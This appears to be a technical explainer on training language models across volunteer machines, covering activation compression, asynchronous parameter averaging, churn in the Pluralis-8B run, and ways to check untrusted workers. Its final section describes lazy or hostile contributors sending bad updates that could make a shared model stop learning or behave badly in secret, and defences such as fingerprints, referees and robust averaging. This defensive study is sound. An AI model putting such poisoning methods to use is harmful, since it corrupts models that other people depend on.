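Here *X* is the table of activations, and *F* holds fixed starting numbers for the text's tokens, which the sender and receiver both have. *U* lists the directions, which are perpendicular to one another and have length 1. Pluralis-8B uses about 51 directions, so each token takes about 51 numbers instead of 5,120, and the table shrinks from 671 to 6.7 Mbit.

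A model with width three and a single direction, (0.6, 0.8, 0), shows why no information is lost. Suppose a token's fixed numbers are (1, 2, 3) and two blocks have added 5 and −2 times the direction. The activations are then (2.8, 4.4, 3). The sender subtracts the fixed numbers, which leaves (1.8, 2.4, 0), and sends the single coordinate 3. The receiver multiplies the direction by 3, adds the fixed numbers and recovers the original activations, (2.8, 4.4, 3).

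In the backward pass, the worker sends only the part of the gradient that lies in the subspace. Earlier blocks can only make additions within the subspace, so the discarded part would not change any of their updates.

Ramasinghe and colleagues first tried confining the whole token embedding table to the subspace, but this made the model worse, so they split the table into a fixed part, which can point in any direction, and a trainable part inside the subspace. Their original version also stored the output matrices at full width and projected them back into the subspace after every step. Pluralis-8B stores only the coordinates, which gives it 8.6 billion trainable parameters instead of the roughly 12 billion it would have without the restriction. A middle-stage worker holds about 0.9 billion of the 8.6 billion, which take 14.5 GB at 16 bytes each, compared with 138 GB for the whole model.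 Agora moves the optimizer's share of the worker's 14.5 GB to main memory.

The exactness applies only to the transfer. The blocks of Pluralis-8B can write their results in only 51 of 5,120 directions, and this restriction might make the model learn less well.

### Keeping the replicas together

The replicas of a stage take their optimizer steps separately, so their parameters drift apart. Avraham and colleagues estimate that a block of this width has about 310 million parameters, or 10 Gbit at 32 bits each. Averaging one block would take 50 seconds at 200 Mbit/s, about as long as a whole optimizer step took in the run.

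Agora averages parameters instead of gradients because a gradient is useful only for the step that produced it, so every worker would have to wait for the exchange to finish. Parameters change only slightly from step to step, so an average that is a few steps old is still useful. Every 20 steps, the replicas average 5 per cent of their parameters while training continues, which cuts the traffic per block from 10 Gbit to 0.5 Gbit. Each round averages the next 5 per cent, so 20 rounds cover every parameter once, which takes about five and a half hours at 50 seconds a step.

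Because training continues, the average is out of date when it arrives. Agora therefore adds it as a correction. For the parameters in the current round, replica *j* computes

θ*ⱼ*(new) = θ*ⱼ*(now) + (average of all snapshots − snapshot*ⱼ*)

where a snapshot is the replica's value when the round began. Suppose that two replicas start a round with a parameter at 1.00 and 1.20, so the average is 1.10. While the exchange runs, the first replica's training moves its value to 0.97. Overwriting that with 1.10 would erase the progress. The correction is 1.10 − 1.00 = 0.10, which gives 1.07 and keeps the change of −0.03. The rule is a special case of one in *AsyncMesh* (2026), whose experiments with asynchronous averaging matched fully synchronous training.

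A middle stage of four blocks actually exchanged about 1,450 Mbit, less than the estimate implies, because the subspace method makes two of the large matrices in each block much narrower. Spread over 20 steps, this averages about 1.5 Mbit/s. The compressed activations needed far more, roughly 55 Mbit/s of downloads per middle-stage worker at the run's usual speed. Splitting a model therefore makes activations, rather than parameters, the main load on the link, even after the activations are compressed by a factor of 100.

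When replicas have different parameters, one cannot replace another partway through processing a text, because a worker that repeats the forward pass with slightly different parameters gets slightly wrong gradients. Agora therefore sends the backward pass to the worker that ran the forward pass. Avraham and colleagues tested this rule on a model of about a billion parameters. Without it, the loss was about 0.4 higher after 8,000 steps, which is a large gap for a language model.

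In Pluralis-8B, the replicas drifted apart slightly faster than their average moved. Avraham and colleagues suggest that averaging every 10 steps might have been better, and traffic was low enough to allow this easily.

### The Pluralis-8B run

The run lasted from 14 May to 23 June 2026. Pluralis ran the first 5,000 steps on its own machines and then opened the five middle stages to contributors, who used mostly consumer GPUs. The table shows the stages during the run's most stable period.

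| Stage | Blocks | Workers | Time GPUs were busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6, plus the token table | 8, all Pluralis | 87% |
| Five middle stages | 4 each | 4 Pluralis and about 12 contributors each | 42–50% |
| Last | 6, plus output layer and loss | 16, all Pluralis | 81% |

The swarm trained on about 170,000 tokens a second once it had settled. The average over the full 40 days was nearer 145,000, because the run started slowly and throughput dipped twice, once when one stage lost many workers and once when trainers dropped out. Avraham and colleagues give the total as 500 billion tokens, which fits 60,000 steps of 2,048 texts. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists 531.8 billion for the same run, with no explanation for the difference.

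The swarm processed 4.2 tokens for every trillion operations its GPUs could theoretically have performed, about 63 per cent of the centralised baseline. According to Pluralis' public dashboard, that baseline was 6.74 tokens, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100 GPUs. Much of the loss came from the middle stages, where Pluralis kept spare workers so that departures would not slow the run. The measure counts only GPUs and leaves out the machines that ran the trainers.

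An early snapshot of the dashboard showed contributors supplying 8 per cent of the pooled computing power. In the stable period they probably supplied about 44 per cent, assuming Pluralis' machines in the middle stages were as powerful as those at the ends.

The final training loss was 2.41, a perplexity of about 11. Avraham and colleagues compared this run with a reference run on the same data, on a uniform cluster with reliable connections. The reference run's loss was slightly lower, by a margin they describe as small but do not quantify. The reference run stopped after 27,000 steps, so there is no comparison for more than half of the swarm's run.

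The model was also unfinished when it reached a loss of 2.41. The learning rate was scheduled to fall over 154,900 steps, enough to cover all 1.3 trillion tokens of the data set, but it was still above 60 per cent of its peak when the run ended. Loss normally keeps falling as the learning rate comes down.

### What the compression costs

The reference model used the same subspace and sparse averaging as the swarm. Comparing the two shows that unreliable machines and home connections did little damage, but it can't show how much damage the restriction to 51 directions did, because both models had that restriction.

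Avraham and colleagues came closer to answering that question with the billion-parameter model. They trained it for about 10,000 steps, once with the original subspace method and once with the version used for Pluralis-8B, and both loss curves matched the loss curve of a centralised run. However, they describe the centralised run only as data-parallel, so it may have had the same restriction. The smaller model was also compressed only 51 times, from a width of 2,048 to 40 directions, about half the compression of Pluralis-8B.

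Ramasinghe and colleagues report more direct evidence. In their tests with billion-parameter models, compression of up to 100 times did not slow learning, and models trained over 80 Mbit/s links kept pace with centralised training at 100 Gbit/s. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model across four regions, with results comparable to those over data-centre connections. Snewin writes in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that others have replicated the method at one billion parameters. The evidence that compression does little harm to learning is therefore good at that size. At eight billion parameters, the evidence comes from Pluralis' own experiments, and the longest run was not compared with an uncompressed one.

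### Before and after Pluralis-8B

Node0, Pluralis' public run of September 2025, had already used the subspace method to train a model with 7.5 billion parameters. The run involved more than 1,700 consumer GPUs but processed only 36.6 billion tokens, about a fourteenth of the later run's total.

The main difference was how the replicas stayed in sync. Node0's workers averaged their gradients at every step, after compressing them 64-fold, from 800 MB per block to 12.5 MB. The compression method, PowerSGD, replaces a large table of gradients with the product of two thin ones. The messages were small, but every worker had to wait for them. Snewin reports that averaging failed often and that some workers averaged with only 10 per cent of their peers. Pluralis had workers carry on after failures instead of retrying, and corrected the resulting drift by averaging a fraction of the parameters every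 five steps. Pluralis-8B kept this parameter averaging but dropped the gradient averaging.

A newer run, Pluralis-13B, trained on 62.4 billion tokens in September 2026 to test changes to the system. Workers now pass activations directly to one another, and according to Pluralis' *Training Architecture*, those in the first stage supply the texts themselves. With seven stages, these changes would cut the one-way trips in a forward pass from 14 to 6. But the swarm also depends more on its operator, because workers find one another through a central store on Pluralis' own machines. Pluralis-8B used a distributed hash table, whose response times rose about tenfold when contributors joined.

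### Training the parts separately

*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) splits a model into pieces of a few transformer blocks and trains each piece on its own task, so machines send each other no activations during training. A worker shows its piece some text and a noisy version of what comes next, and the piece learns to predict the real continuation. Each piece learns to remove a different amount of noise. Workers training the same piece average their updates to it and exchange nothing else. To generate text, the finished model starts from pure noise and passes it through the pieces in order, from the noisiest level to the cleanest.

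On Wikipedia text, read one byte at a time, the best model reached a loss of 1.359, compared with about 1.32 for a transformer trained in the usual way. (Losses per byte are not comparable with Pluralis-8B's loss per token.) With too little noise, the pieces could still make out the right answer during training, so their training losses were excellent, but they failed when they had to start from pure noise.

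That best result came from a single GPU. Six workers training a shared model on one server reached a loss of 1.385, and a run over the public internet reduced the loss from 5.580 to 1.811. In a simulation of slow links, the loss was 1.913 when 86 per cent of updates arrived in time, about the same as the 1.910 with perfect connections, but it rose to 2.290 when only 22 per cent arrived in time.

The pieces also have to be fairly large to learn well. Toth and Oprisa divided a model of about 12 blocks in different ways and trained each version briefly. Three pieces of four blocks each reached a loss of 2.196, while twelve pieces of one block each reached a worse loss of 2.728. These models were tiny, with an optimizer that took up less than 0.2 GB per worker. Toth and Oprisa have not trained a model with billions of parameters this way, so it is unclear whether a piece small enough to fit on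 a gaming GPU would be large enough to learn its task.

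## Unequal and disappearing machines during training

Compression makes the messages in a training swarm small enough for home connections, but the swarm must also handle machines that run at very different speeds or leave mid-computation. In these cases, ordinary training software either stops or runs at the pace of the slowest machine.

### Why one lost machine stops an average

In a common form of all-reduce, four workers averaging 400 numbers divide the job into slices. Worker 1 collects everyone's copies of numbers 1 to 100, averages them and sends the result back. Worker 2 does the same for numbers 101 to 200, and so on. This spreads the traffic evenly, but every worker has to send its own numbers and also average a slice for the others. If worker 3 disconnects, nobody has the average of numbers 201 to 300, and the other three are left waiting for its copies of the numbers they are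 averaging.

Standard software fixes the list of participants when a job starts. According to Avraham and colleagues, if one participant disappears, the others wait until a time limit expires, and then the software ends the whole job.

### Averaging in small, changing groups

*Moshpit SGD* (Ryabinin, Gorbunov and colleagues, 2021) averages in small groups, so that a failure affects only the members of one group. For example, nine workers holding the numbers 1 to 9 could be arranged in a grid. Each row averages its numbers in round 1, and each column does the same in round 2.

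| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | all hold 2 | all hold 5 |
| Row 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | all hold 5 | all hold 5 |
| Row 3 | 7 | 8 | 9 | all hold 8 | all hold 5 |

Two rounds give the exact average, although no worker communicated with more than four others. The groups need no coordinator. Each member of a group averages a different slice, and the number of that slice becomes the name of its next group in a distributed hash table, so two workers that have just shared a group go to different groups in the next round. If a worker fails, its group skips the round and the other groups continue.

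With failures the grid is never perfect, so the paper also works out how fast the copies approach the true average when workers form groups at random:

expected spread after *T* rounds = starting spread × ((*r* − 1)/*N* + *r*/*N*²)^*T*

Here *N* is the number of workers, *r* the number of groups, and the spread is the mean squared distance from the true average. With 1,024 workers in groups of 32, the factor is about 0.03, so one round removes 97 per cent of the spread. Even random pairs halve the spread every round. The speed depends mainly on group size and hardly at all on swarm size. The formula assumes that every group completes its round. If some fail, the copies still converge to the average as long as every worker has some chance of success, but the proof for that case does not establish how quickly they converge.

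The paper proves that training takes about as many steps as it would if a central server averaged the workers' parameters exactly. The proof assumes that all workers draw on the same data, that workers can leave but not join, and that departures barely change the average.

In a simulation with 512 to 1,024 workers, ordinary all-reduce was fastest when nothing failed, but it needed too many restarts to be usable once each worker had a 0.5 per cent chance of failing in a round. At that rate, all 512 workers complete a round only about 8 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for a group of 32.

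The researchers also trained real models. On 81 GPUs of three types in two data centres and an office, an image classifier reached 75 per cent accuracy 1.3 times faster than with the best earlier decentralised method. For a language model, they rented 66 cheap GPUs on three continents, with 30 to 66 running at any time. These trained the model 1.5 times faster than one cloud machine with eight V100s and reached the same loss. The rented GPUs had almost three times the cloud machine's raw computing power, so they used it about half as efficiently, but they cost less per hour. The language model had only 18 million parameters, and every worker held a full copy.

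### Sending work in proportion to speed

Splitting a model across machines can also slow training, because a fixed pipeline runs only as fast as its slowest worker. In SWARM parallelism, each trainer tracks the total time each worker in a stage has spent on that trainer's requests, and sends the next batch to the worker with the lowest total. If three workers need one, two and four seconds per batch, they get four, two and one of every seven batches, and each is busy for four seconds. When a worker doesn't answer, the trainer sends the batch to another and stops using the first until it announces itself again.

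Agora uses the same accounting with two refinements. A trainer updates a worker's total when it sends a text, without waiting for the reply, so it does not pile requests on a busy machine. It also starts each new worker with the same total as the busiest worker, because a newcomer that started at zero would receive every text until its total caught up.

The measured times include time spent on the network, which mattered more in Pluralis-8B than the GPU's rated speed. Workers with an L40S card processed 108 batches a minute on average, against 95 for the RTX PRO 6000, which is nominally about 40 per cent faster. Workers within 20 milliseconds processed 98 a minute, and those 60 to 80 milliseconds away processed 58. The effects of GPU type and distance are hard to separate, because half of the nearby workers had L40S cards and none of the most distant ones did.

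Blagoev, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Go With The Flow*, criticise SWARM for choosing one worker at a time. A fast worker in one stage may have poor links to the next, so the best choice at each step may not give the quickest route. In their system, workers exchange requests to find faster routes together, which shortened training by up to 45 per cent in tests where machines in ten locations frequently left. They also argue that when a machine crashes during SWARM's backward pass, the whole pipeline must process that batch again. But in the design Ryabinin and colleagues describe, replicas hold identical parameters, so a trainer can send the gradient to another replica. This second criticism may therefore apply more to the software than to the design.

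Routing can't help when a whole stage runs short of workers, so every five minutes SWARM moves one worker from the stage with the shortest queues to the stage with the longest. Ryabinin and colleagues simulated this with a 32-hour record of cloud machines joining and leaving. The table shows throughput as a percentage of the best possible.

| Workers change stage | Whole period | First hour | Last hour |
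|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 82.7 | 99.0 | 45.4 |
| Every 300 seconds | 95.8 | 99.4 | 88.9 |
| Every 60 seconds | 97.6 | 99.8 | 91.7 |

When machines did not switch stages, the swarm had lost more than half of its potential speed by the end. In Pluralis-8B, workers kept their stages, and an admission service sent each newcomer to a stage that needed another worker. This kept about a fifth of the contributors on each of the five middle stages throughout, but only because new machines kept arriving.

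### Why the backward pass has to go back

In SWARM any replica can run the backward pass, but in Agora only the worker that ran the forward pass computes the exact gradient, because the replicas' parameters have drifted apart. Take a stage with a single parameter θ that turns its input *x* into θ² × *x*. The gradient for θ is 2 × θ × *x* × *g*, where *g* is the gradient that comes back from the next stage. Suppose *x* = 1, *g* = 0.5, and a replica at θ = 1.0 ran the forward pass. That replica computes a gradient of 1.0, while a replica at θ = 1.1 computes 1.1. The second replica also has the wrong *g*, which was computed from the first replica's output, and its own output would have been different. Agora's trainers therefore choose another replica only if the original worker has gone. In the billion-parameter test of this rule, the run without it began to fall behind after about 1,000 steps.

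### Rounds that finish with whatever arrived

Agora averages a whole stage at once, without Moshpit's small groups, but allows the average to be incomplete. A round in the background of training goes like this:

1. The replicas of a stage announce themselves in the hash table and wait up to 40 seconds for the others. Any that fail to appear miss the round.
2. Each replica sends its copy of every slice to the machine in charge of that slice, the reducer. A reducer drops any sender that stalls for 30 seconds.
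3. The reducer averages the copies it has, giving more weight to replicas that have processed more texts, and sends back the result.
4. A replica that has not received a slice after 60 seconds keeps its own values for it until a later round.

Losing a sender affects the other machines very little, but losing a reducer leaves every replica without the average for that reducer's slice. In Pluralis-8B, only Pluralis' own machines were reducers, and contributors' machines were only senders.

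Data centres are moving in a similar direction. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes a system in which several groups of chips each train a full copy of the model. All the groups depend on a central synchroniser, which waits for a minimum number of them, allows a short grace period for the others, and averages the copies it has. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips that each failed once a year, a chip failed about every 13 seconds. A single group that could continue with fewer chips spent 40 per cent of its time on useful work, while 16 separate groups spent 86 per cent.

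### Joining a run in progress

A new machine has the opposite problem to a departing one, since its parameters are old. If 15 replicas hold a parameter at 1.00 and a newcomer joins with 0.60, a plain average gives 0.975, and all 15 lose some of their progress. In Agora, a contributor's machine goes through five steps before it can influence the others:

1. **Queue.** The machine applies to the Authorizer, Pluralis' admission service. For Pluralis-8B it needed a GPU with at least 24 GB of memory, 80 GB of main memory, a 200 Mbit/s download link and a delay of no more than 80 milliseconds. The Authorizer lets machines in gradually, because the hash table has to reorganise itself for each one.
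2. **Old checkpoint.** While it waits, the machine downloads its stage's parameters and optimizer data from cloud storage. Pluralis saved these every 500 steps, or about every seven hours.
3. **400 steps of receiving.** The machine takes part in averaging with a weight of zero, so it receives the average and adds nothing. Trainers send it no texts. By the end, the averaging has covered every parameter once.
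4. **100 steps of warming up.** The machine processes real texts but still has no weight in the average. This refreshes AdamW's running averages, which replicas do not exchange. After 100 steps, the old values count for only 0.6 per cent of the slowest of these.
5. **Full membership.** Its texts now count towards the batch and its parameters towards the average.

The newcomer does no training during the 400 steps, so the first slice it received is almost 400 steps old when the last one arrives. The newcomer therefore matches the other replicas only approximately, but Avraham and colleagues saw no significant jumps in the loss or the gradients when machines became full members. The waiting phases also screen out unreliable machines, because a machine that misses two of any three averaging rounds has to leave before it has contributed anything.

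As a side effect, stages with newcomers had to process extra texts to make up for those that did not count, so their step counters fell behind by up to 540 steps. This only put them slightly earlier on the learning rate schedule.

At 50 seconds per training step, steps 3 and 4 of joining take about seven hours, so a PC that someone lends for an evening never becomes a full member. The run lasted 34 days, with about 61 contributors' machines at a time and 669 arrivals, so the average stay was about three days. Catching up took roughly a tenth of that stay.

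### Churn in Pluralis-8B

Pluralis limited the run to 60 contributors' machines at a time, though the number occasionally went over. The run reached that limit within two days of opening and stayed there for the remaining five weeks, while there were 669 joins and 607 departures, including repeats by the same machine. Replacements were plentiful, as 89 per cent of the rejected requests to join came when the run was full.

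Averaging rounds were rarely complete. In a typical middle stage, the four reducers received 99 to 100 per cent of the data on average. Sending the averaged slices back was less reliable, and the machine that received the fewest in a round commonly got only three of the four. Rounds in these stages took up to eight times as long once contributors had joined. Avraham and colleagues attributed the failures to broken connections, departures and uneven network delays; slow uploads alone did not explain them.

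The most serious disturbance came near step 40,000, when many contributors' machines left at the same time. The loss rose briefly and recovered without intervention within a few thousand steps, or roughly one to two days. The report does not establish why they left, but it lists an owner's decision, a provider's outage and a network fault as possible causes of such exits. The dip in throughput near step 38,000, when one middle stage lost many workers, may have been part of the same event.

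Around steps 10,000, 40,000 and 50,000, averaging failed more often and the replicas drifted further apart, until the next successful rounds brought them back together. Avraham and colleagues measured the drift only on Pluralis' machines, so the contributors' replicas probably drifted further than the ones they measured.

### Deliberate slowdowns and failures

A public run can't show how much disturbance would have been too much. Avraham and colleagues looked for the limit with a billion-parameter model split into four stages, with up to 16 workers per stage.

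The first experiment tested workers of unequal speed. All had the same L40S GPU, but the researchers slowed some by restricting their network links. The fastest worker in a stage then processed about two, four or ten times as many texts as the slower ones. Across 87 arrivals and 87 departures, the loss generally tracked that of a run with equally fast workers and no arrivals or departures. Weighting by texts helps explain this, since a worker that processes a tenth as many texts has a tenth as much influence on the average.

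The researchers then added 36 workers with delays of 80 milliseconds. Individual averaging rounds took up to 277 seconds, and seven of the new workers failed so often that they removed themselves. The loss fell more slowly during this phase and faster again afterwards. The experiment shows that training tolerates very unequal amounts of work. It provides less evidence about mixing GPUs with different amounts of memory or different number formats.

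The second experiment kept the workers equal and deliberately made averaging fail. Some workers hung or quit while sending their data or returning the averages. The failures grew from one round in five to every round. Learning slowed markedly between about steps 9,000 and 12,000, when fewer than roughly 85 per cent of the expected workers completed each round. Participation rose again as the failing workers left, reaching 100 per cent at about step 14,000. The loss then fell from about 3.04 to 2.97 by the end of the run.

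At 85 per cent, two of a stage's 16 replicas can miss a round, but not three. The figure is a rough guide because it comes from one run in which participation changed over time. A firmer estimate would need separate runs at fixed participation levels, and larger models might have a different limit.

The experiment led to Agora's rule that a worker shuts itself down after failing two of its last three averaging rounds. An earlier version required two failures in a row, so a worker that failed every other round would never have been removed. Each worker applies the rule to itself because Pluralis has no access to contributors' machines. A removed worker can apply again, but it has to go back through the queue and the catch-up phases.

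### What depended on Pluralis

Avraham and colleagues write that "this run was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". Pluralis kept control of the parts whose loss would have done the most harm:

- **The first and last stages.** Only Pluralis' machines held these, and without either stage no text could complete its route.
- **The reducers.** Four Pluralis machines in each middle stage computed all of its averages.
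- **The checkpoints.** Pluralis' machines saved the copies that every new contributor started from.
- **Admission.** The Authorizer decided who could join and which stage they served. It also issued short-lived credentials that machines show each other, so a long failure of this one service would eventually have shut contributors out.
- **The data.** Pluralis tracked which text each trainer had used up and assigned it more.

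The run is therefore good evidence that a swarm can tolerate constant churn among contributors who provide a large share of its computing power, as long as a stable group of machines supports them. It does not show what would happen without that group. The contributors may also have been steadier than households would be. Their machines had a median of 504 GB of main memory, far more than a gaming PC, and Pluralis says its contributors include cloud instances and small commercial GPU providers as well as home computers.

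Some of the dependence looks removable. In a separate test, the researchers killed four Pluralis workers in one stage during an averaging round. That round was incomplete, but later rounds were normal, so reducers need not be perfectly reliable. The subspace method also shrank the billion-parameter model's first stage to about the size of a middle stage, which could let contributors hold it. The last stage is harder to hand over to them because it needs the most computing power.

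SWARM's four-week run on reclaimable cloud machines comes closer to training without a reliable core. The design needs only one live worker in each stage and one trainer. But the researchers rented all the machines themselves, so the run involved no separate owners or home connections. Neither run combined unreliable machines in every role with many independent owners. In its documentation for Agora, Pluralis says that training should be able to continue, more slowly, if a government cut off access to cloud GPUs. Pluralis-8B could not have continued, since its first and last stages ran in the cloud.

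## Checking work done by strangers

A machine that stays connected to a swarm and returns wrong numbers is harder to catch than one that leaves, because wrong activations look much like right ones. The machine may be faulty, with a failing memory chip or an overheating GPU. Its owner may be lazy and collect credit for invented results or for results from a model that needs less computation. Or its owner may be hostile and want to change the outcome.

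| Machine | Harm to one user's reply | Harm to a shared training run |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Garbled or slightly worse text | Bad gradients until someone notices |
| Lazy | Text from a weaker model than promised | Noise, or no learning, in place of useful updates |
| Hostile | Text that the attacker has influenced | A model that stops learning or behaves badly in secret |

Paid services may already be lowering quality to save money. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a test in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave outputs that were statistically incompatible with the original weights. Some of the mismatches may have come from setup mistakes, but providers save a lot of money by quantising models or using smaller ones, and customers have had little chance of noticing.

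Errors do more lasting damage in training than in text generation. A wrong result from a Petals server spoils one client's reply, which the client can discard. In a shared training run, a wrong update changes the parameters that every later step starts from, and averaging spreads the error to other replicas. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Pluralis, describes another problem that arises when the model is split into stages. An error in an early stage can grow as it passes through later ones, so an honest worker further along may look like the culprit. In one test, a quarter of the workers in each stage were malicious, though only some of them were active at a time. Without any checks, the final loss was as high as 11.76, compared with 3.82 for a normal run. A model with a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the size Llama 3 uses, would get 11.76 by guessing at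 random.

### The Petals deposit scheme

In 2022, Borzunov and colleagues suggested a way to make cheating in Petals expensive:

1. A server deposits points as a pledge that its outputs are correct. In return, it may charge more for its work.
2. For each request, it publishes a cryptographic hash of the input and the output. A hash is a short code calculated from the data, and changing a single bit of the data gives a completely different code.
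3. Anyone who has the input can run the same blocks and compare the hashes.
4. If the hashes differ and a trusted third party confirms it, the person who found the mismatch receives the pledge. That may be a client with doubts about a reply, or a "bounty hunter" who sends requests to many servers to catch errors.

The pledge has to be large because most requests go unchecked. If faking an answer saves one point and someone checks one request in 100, a server that cheats loses points on average only if the pledge is more than 99 points.

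Borzunov and colleagues acknowledge that users could still receive wrong outputs. The scheme also depends on a third party that everyone trusts and that can run the blocks itself. Bounty hunters earn money only when they find cheats, so if the scheme worked well, few people would have a reason to keep checking. A hostile owner might also accept losing a pledge to alter an important reply.

A checker needs every input since the start of the session to rebuild the server's attention cache. Even with all the inputs, an honest checker with a different GPU would often get a different hash.

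### Why honest machines disagree

Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order of operations can change the answer. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts from the left, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding the last number gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. GPUs keep more digits, but they add up thousands of products for each number they output, and the order of addition depends on the type of GPU, its software and how many texts it processes together.

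Rounding differences between honest machines are tiny, but a hash treats any difference as a mismatch. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can also change which one the model picks, and everything after that token may differ. A useful check therefore has to tolerate these differences and still detect a server that uses the wrong model.

### Recomputing a sample

The simplest check is to repeat some of the work on a trusted machine. If a server fakes a share *f* of its replies and a checker repeats *n* of them, chosen at random, then

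chance of catching it = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

With 50 random checks, a server that fakes one reply in ten has a 99.5 per cent chance of being caught, compared with 5 per cent for one that fakes a single reply in 1,000. Sampling therefore works well against owners who cheat to save computation, because they have to cheat often to save much, but it is likely to miss a hostile owner who waits to fake one particular reply.

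Rerunning the model to check a reply takes less time than generating the reply, because the checker already has the complete text and needs only one forward pass. *TOPLOC* (2025) describes a checking method of this kind and reports that validation is significantly faster than the original inference.

### Fingerprints of activations

To compare a server's activations with its own, the checker would normally have to download all of them. Fingerprints reduce the amount of data:

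1. While it generates text, the server condenses its activations into a short fingerprint. TOPLOC records the positions and values of the largest numbers in the model's last layer. Activation-DiFR, a method from *DiFR* (2025), combines the activations in a few random proportions and keeps only the results.
2. The server sends the fingerprint along with the text.
3. The checker runs a trusted copy of the model on the same text and calculates its own fingerprint.
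4. It accepts the reply if the two fingerprints are close enough, with a tolerance wide enough for ordinary rounding differences.

TOPLOC detected a changed model, prompt or number format in every case in its experiments. *DiFR* tested servers that secretly quantised the model to 4 bits. After only two output tokens, Activation-DiFR ranked a randomly chosen cheating case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one over 99.9 per cent of the time (an AUC above 0.999). *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports a 25 to 75 per cent reduction in communication compared with earlier fingerprints.

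*DiFR* also describes Token-DiFR, a check that sends no extra data. The server and the checker use the same random seed to choose tokens, and the checker tests whether the server's tokens match what the model would have chosen. Token-DiFR reached the same accuracy within 300 tokens, which would take about six minutes to generate at Petals' real-world speed of 0.83 tokens a second, compared with under three seconds for two tokens.

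*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* points out that fingerprints also have a weakness, because a dishonest provider could write any text, run the real model on it afterwards and send a matching fingerprint. Checking the choice of tokens, as Token-DiFR does, makes this harder.

A Petals client is less exposed to this trick because it chooses the tokens itself. It could also send its saved inputs for a stage to a second server with the same blocks and compare the outputs, allowing for rounding differences. This check would double the work for each reply checked, and it would fail if the same dishonest owner ran both servers. The fingerprinting methods were designed for providers that run a whole model, so their error rates may be different for a chain of volunteers' servers.

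### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

When two machines disagree about a long computation, a referee can settle the matter without repeating all of it. Suppose two servers have each carried out all 7,000 block computations of a 100-token BLOOM reply and reached different results:

1. Each server publishes a hash of its result after every block computation.
2. The referee compares the hashes at the halfway point. If they match, the disagreement began in the second half, and otherwise in the first.
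3. The referee halves the remaining stretch again. After at most 13 comparisons, it has found the first block computation on which the servers disagree.
4. It searches within that block in the same way until it reaches a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication. It performs that operation itself and sees which server was wrong.

The referee needs very little computing power, and the method works as long as one of the two servers is honest. But rounding becomes a problem again, because honest machines have to produce identical hashes. They must therefore all use software that fixes the order of the arithmetic, which usually slows them down.

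Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, cite Verde, a system that uses a referee to check machine learning programs. They chose a different approach for their own open training runs because an exact check would reject useful work from a contributor who chooses to depart from the prescribed computation, for example by processing more data than required.

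### Proofs and trusted chips

Cryptographic proofs can verify a computation without repeating it or relying on a referee. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a way for a provider to prove, layer by layer, that a particular set of weights turned a particular input into a particular output, without revealing the weights to the checker. The method is meant to catch providers that run a cheaper model, quantise the model without saying so, or return a stored reply. *TOPLOC* describes the proof methods available in early 2025 as requiring too much computation for language models or being too limited in the operations they support.

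The other option is trusted hardware, meaning chips that can certify which software they are running. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes this as the strongest defence against a provider that swaps models. The paper reports that tests based only on a model's text have difficulty detecting quantisation, and that tests based on token probabilities can detect it only if the checker has a reference copy of the model. It concludes that no software method works in all cases against a determined cheat. Trusted hardware is mostly sold for data centres, so requiring it would exclude most volunteers.

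### Averages that resist a bad update

During training, occasional spot checks may catch an attack too late, because some attacks ruin a run within a few steps. Training systems therefore also try to limit the harm any one update can do.

A plain average of workers' updates lets a single worker change the result by any amount. If nine workers send an update of 0.10 for the same parameter and a tenth sends 100, the average is 10.09, about 100 times too large.

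Centred clipping, a method from 2021, measures each update against the previous average and shortens any difference that is too large:

new average = previous average + mean of clipped differences

If the previous average was 0.08 and the limit is 0.05, the nine honest updates differ from it by 0.02 and pass unchanged. The bad one differs by 99.92, and that difference is reduced to 0.05. The new average is 0.08 + (9 × 0.02 + 0.05) / 10 = 0.103, close to the correct 0.10. Real systems use the same principle but measure the distance over many parameters at once.

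A limit that is too tight also cuts honest updates when training changes direction, while one that is too loose lets more harm through. An attacker can also stay within the limit and push the same way in every round. In the example, the tenth worker can still move the average by up to 0.005 each time, and the next round starts from the shifted average.

The runs behind Covenant-72B used simpler rules that control the size of each update. In an earlier run with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, Lidin and colleagues scaled every contribution to the same length before averaging. They report that this greatly reduced the effect of bad contributors and did not slow learning in a simulation where everyone cooperated. Covenant-72B scaled contributions relative to their median length. Neither rule changes an update's direction, so if nine contributors push a parameter by +1 and one pushes it by −1,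 the average is 0.8 and the run loses a fifth of its progress in that round.

### Scoring updates by how much they help

Gauntlet, the validation system behind Covenant-72B, asks whether an update improves the model. A validator, a machine with its own copy of the model, tests a contributor's pseudo-gradient Δ on a sample of text *D*:

score = L(θ, *D*) − L(θ − β × Δ, *D*)

L is the model's loss, θ its current parameters and β a small step size. If the loss is 2.500 before the update and 2.498 after it, the score is 0.002. A harmful update raises the loss, so its score is negative.

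The score alone would not stop people from copying. Contributors upload their work where others can read it, so a lazy one could submit someone else's pseudo-gradient, or register twice and submit the same one under both names. Gauntlet therefore assigns each contributor its own text for the round and scores the update on both that text and random text. Training on a text usually improves the model more on that text than on others, as these invented figures illustrate:

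| | Score on random text | Score on assigned text | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on its assigned text | 0.0020 | 0.0026 | +1 |
| Copied someone else's update | 0.0020 | 0.0019 | −1 |

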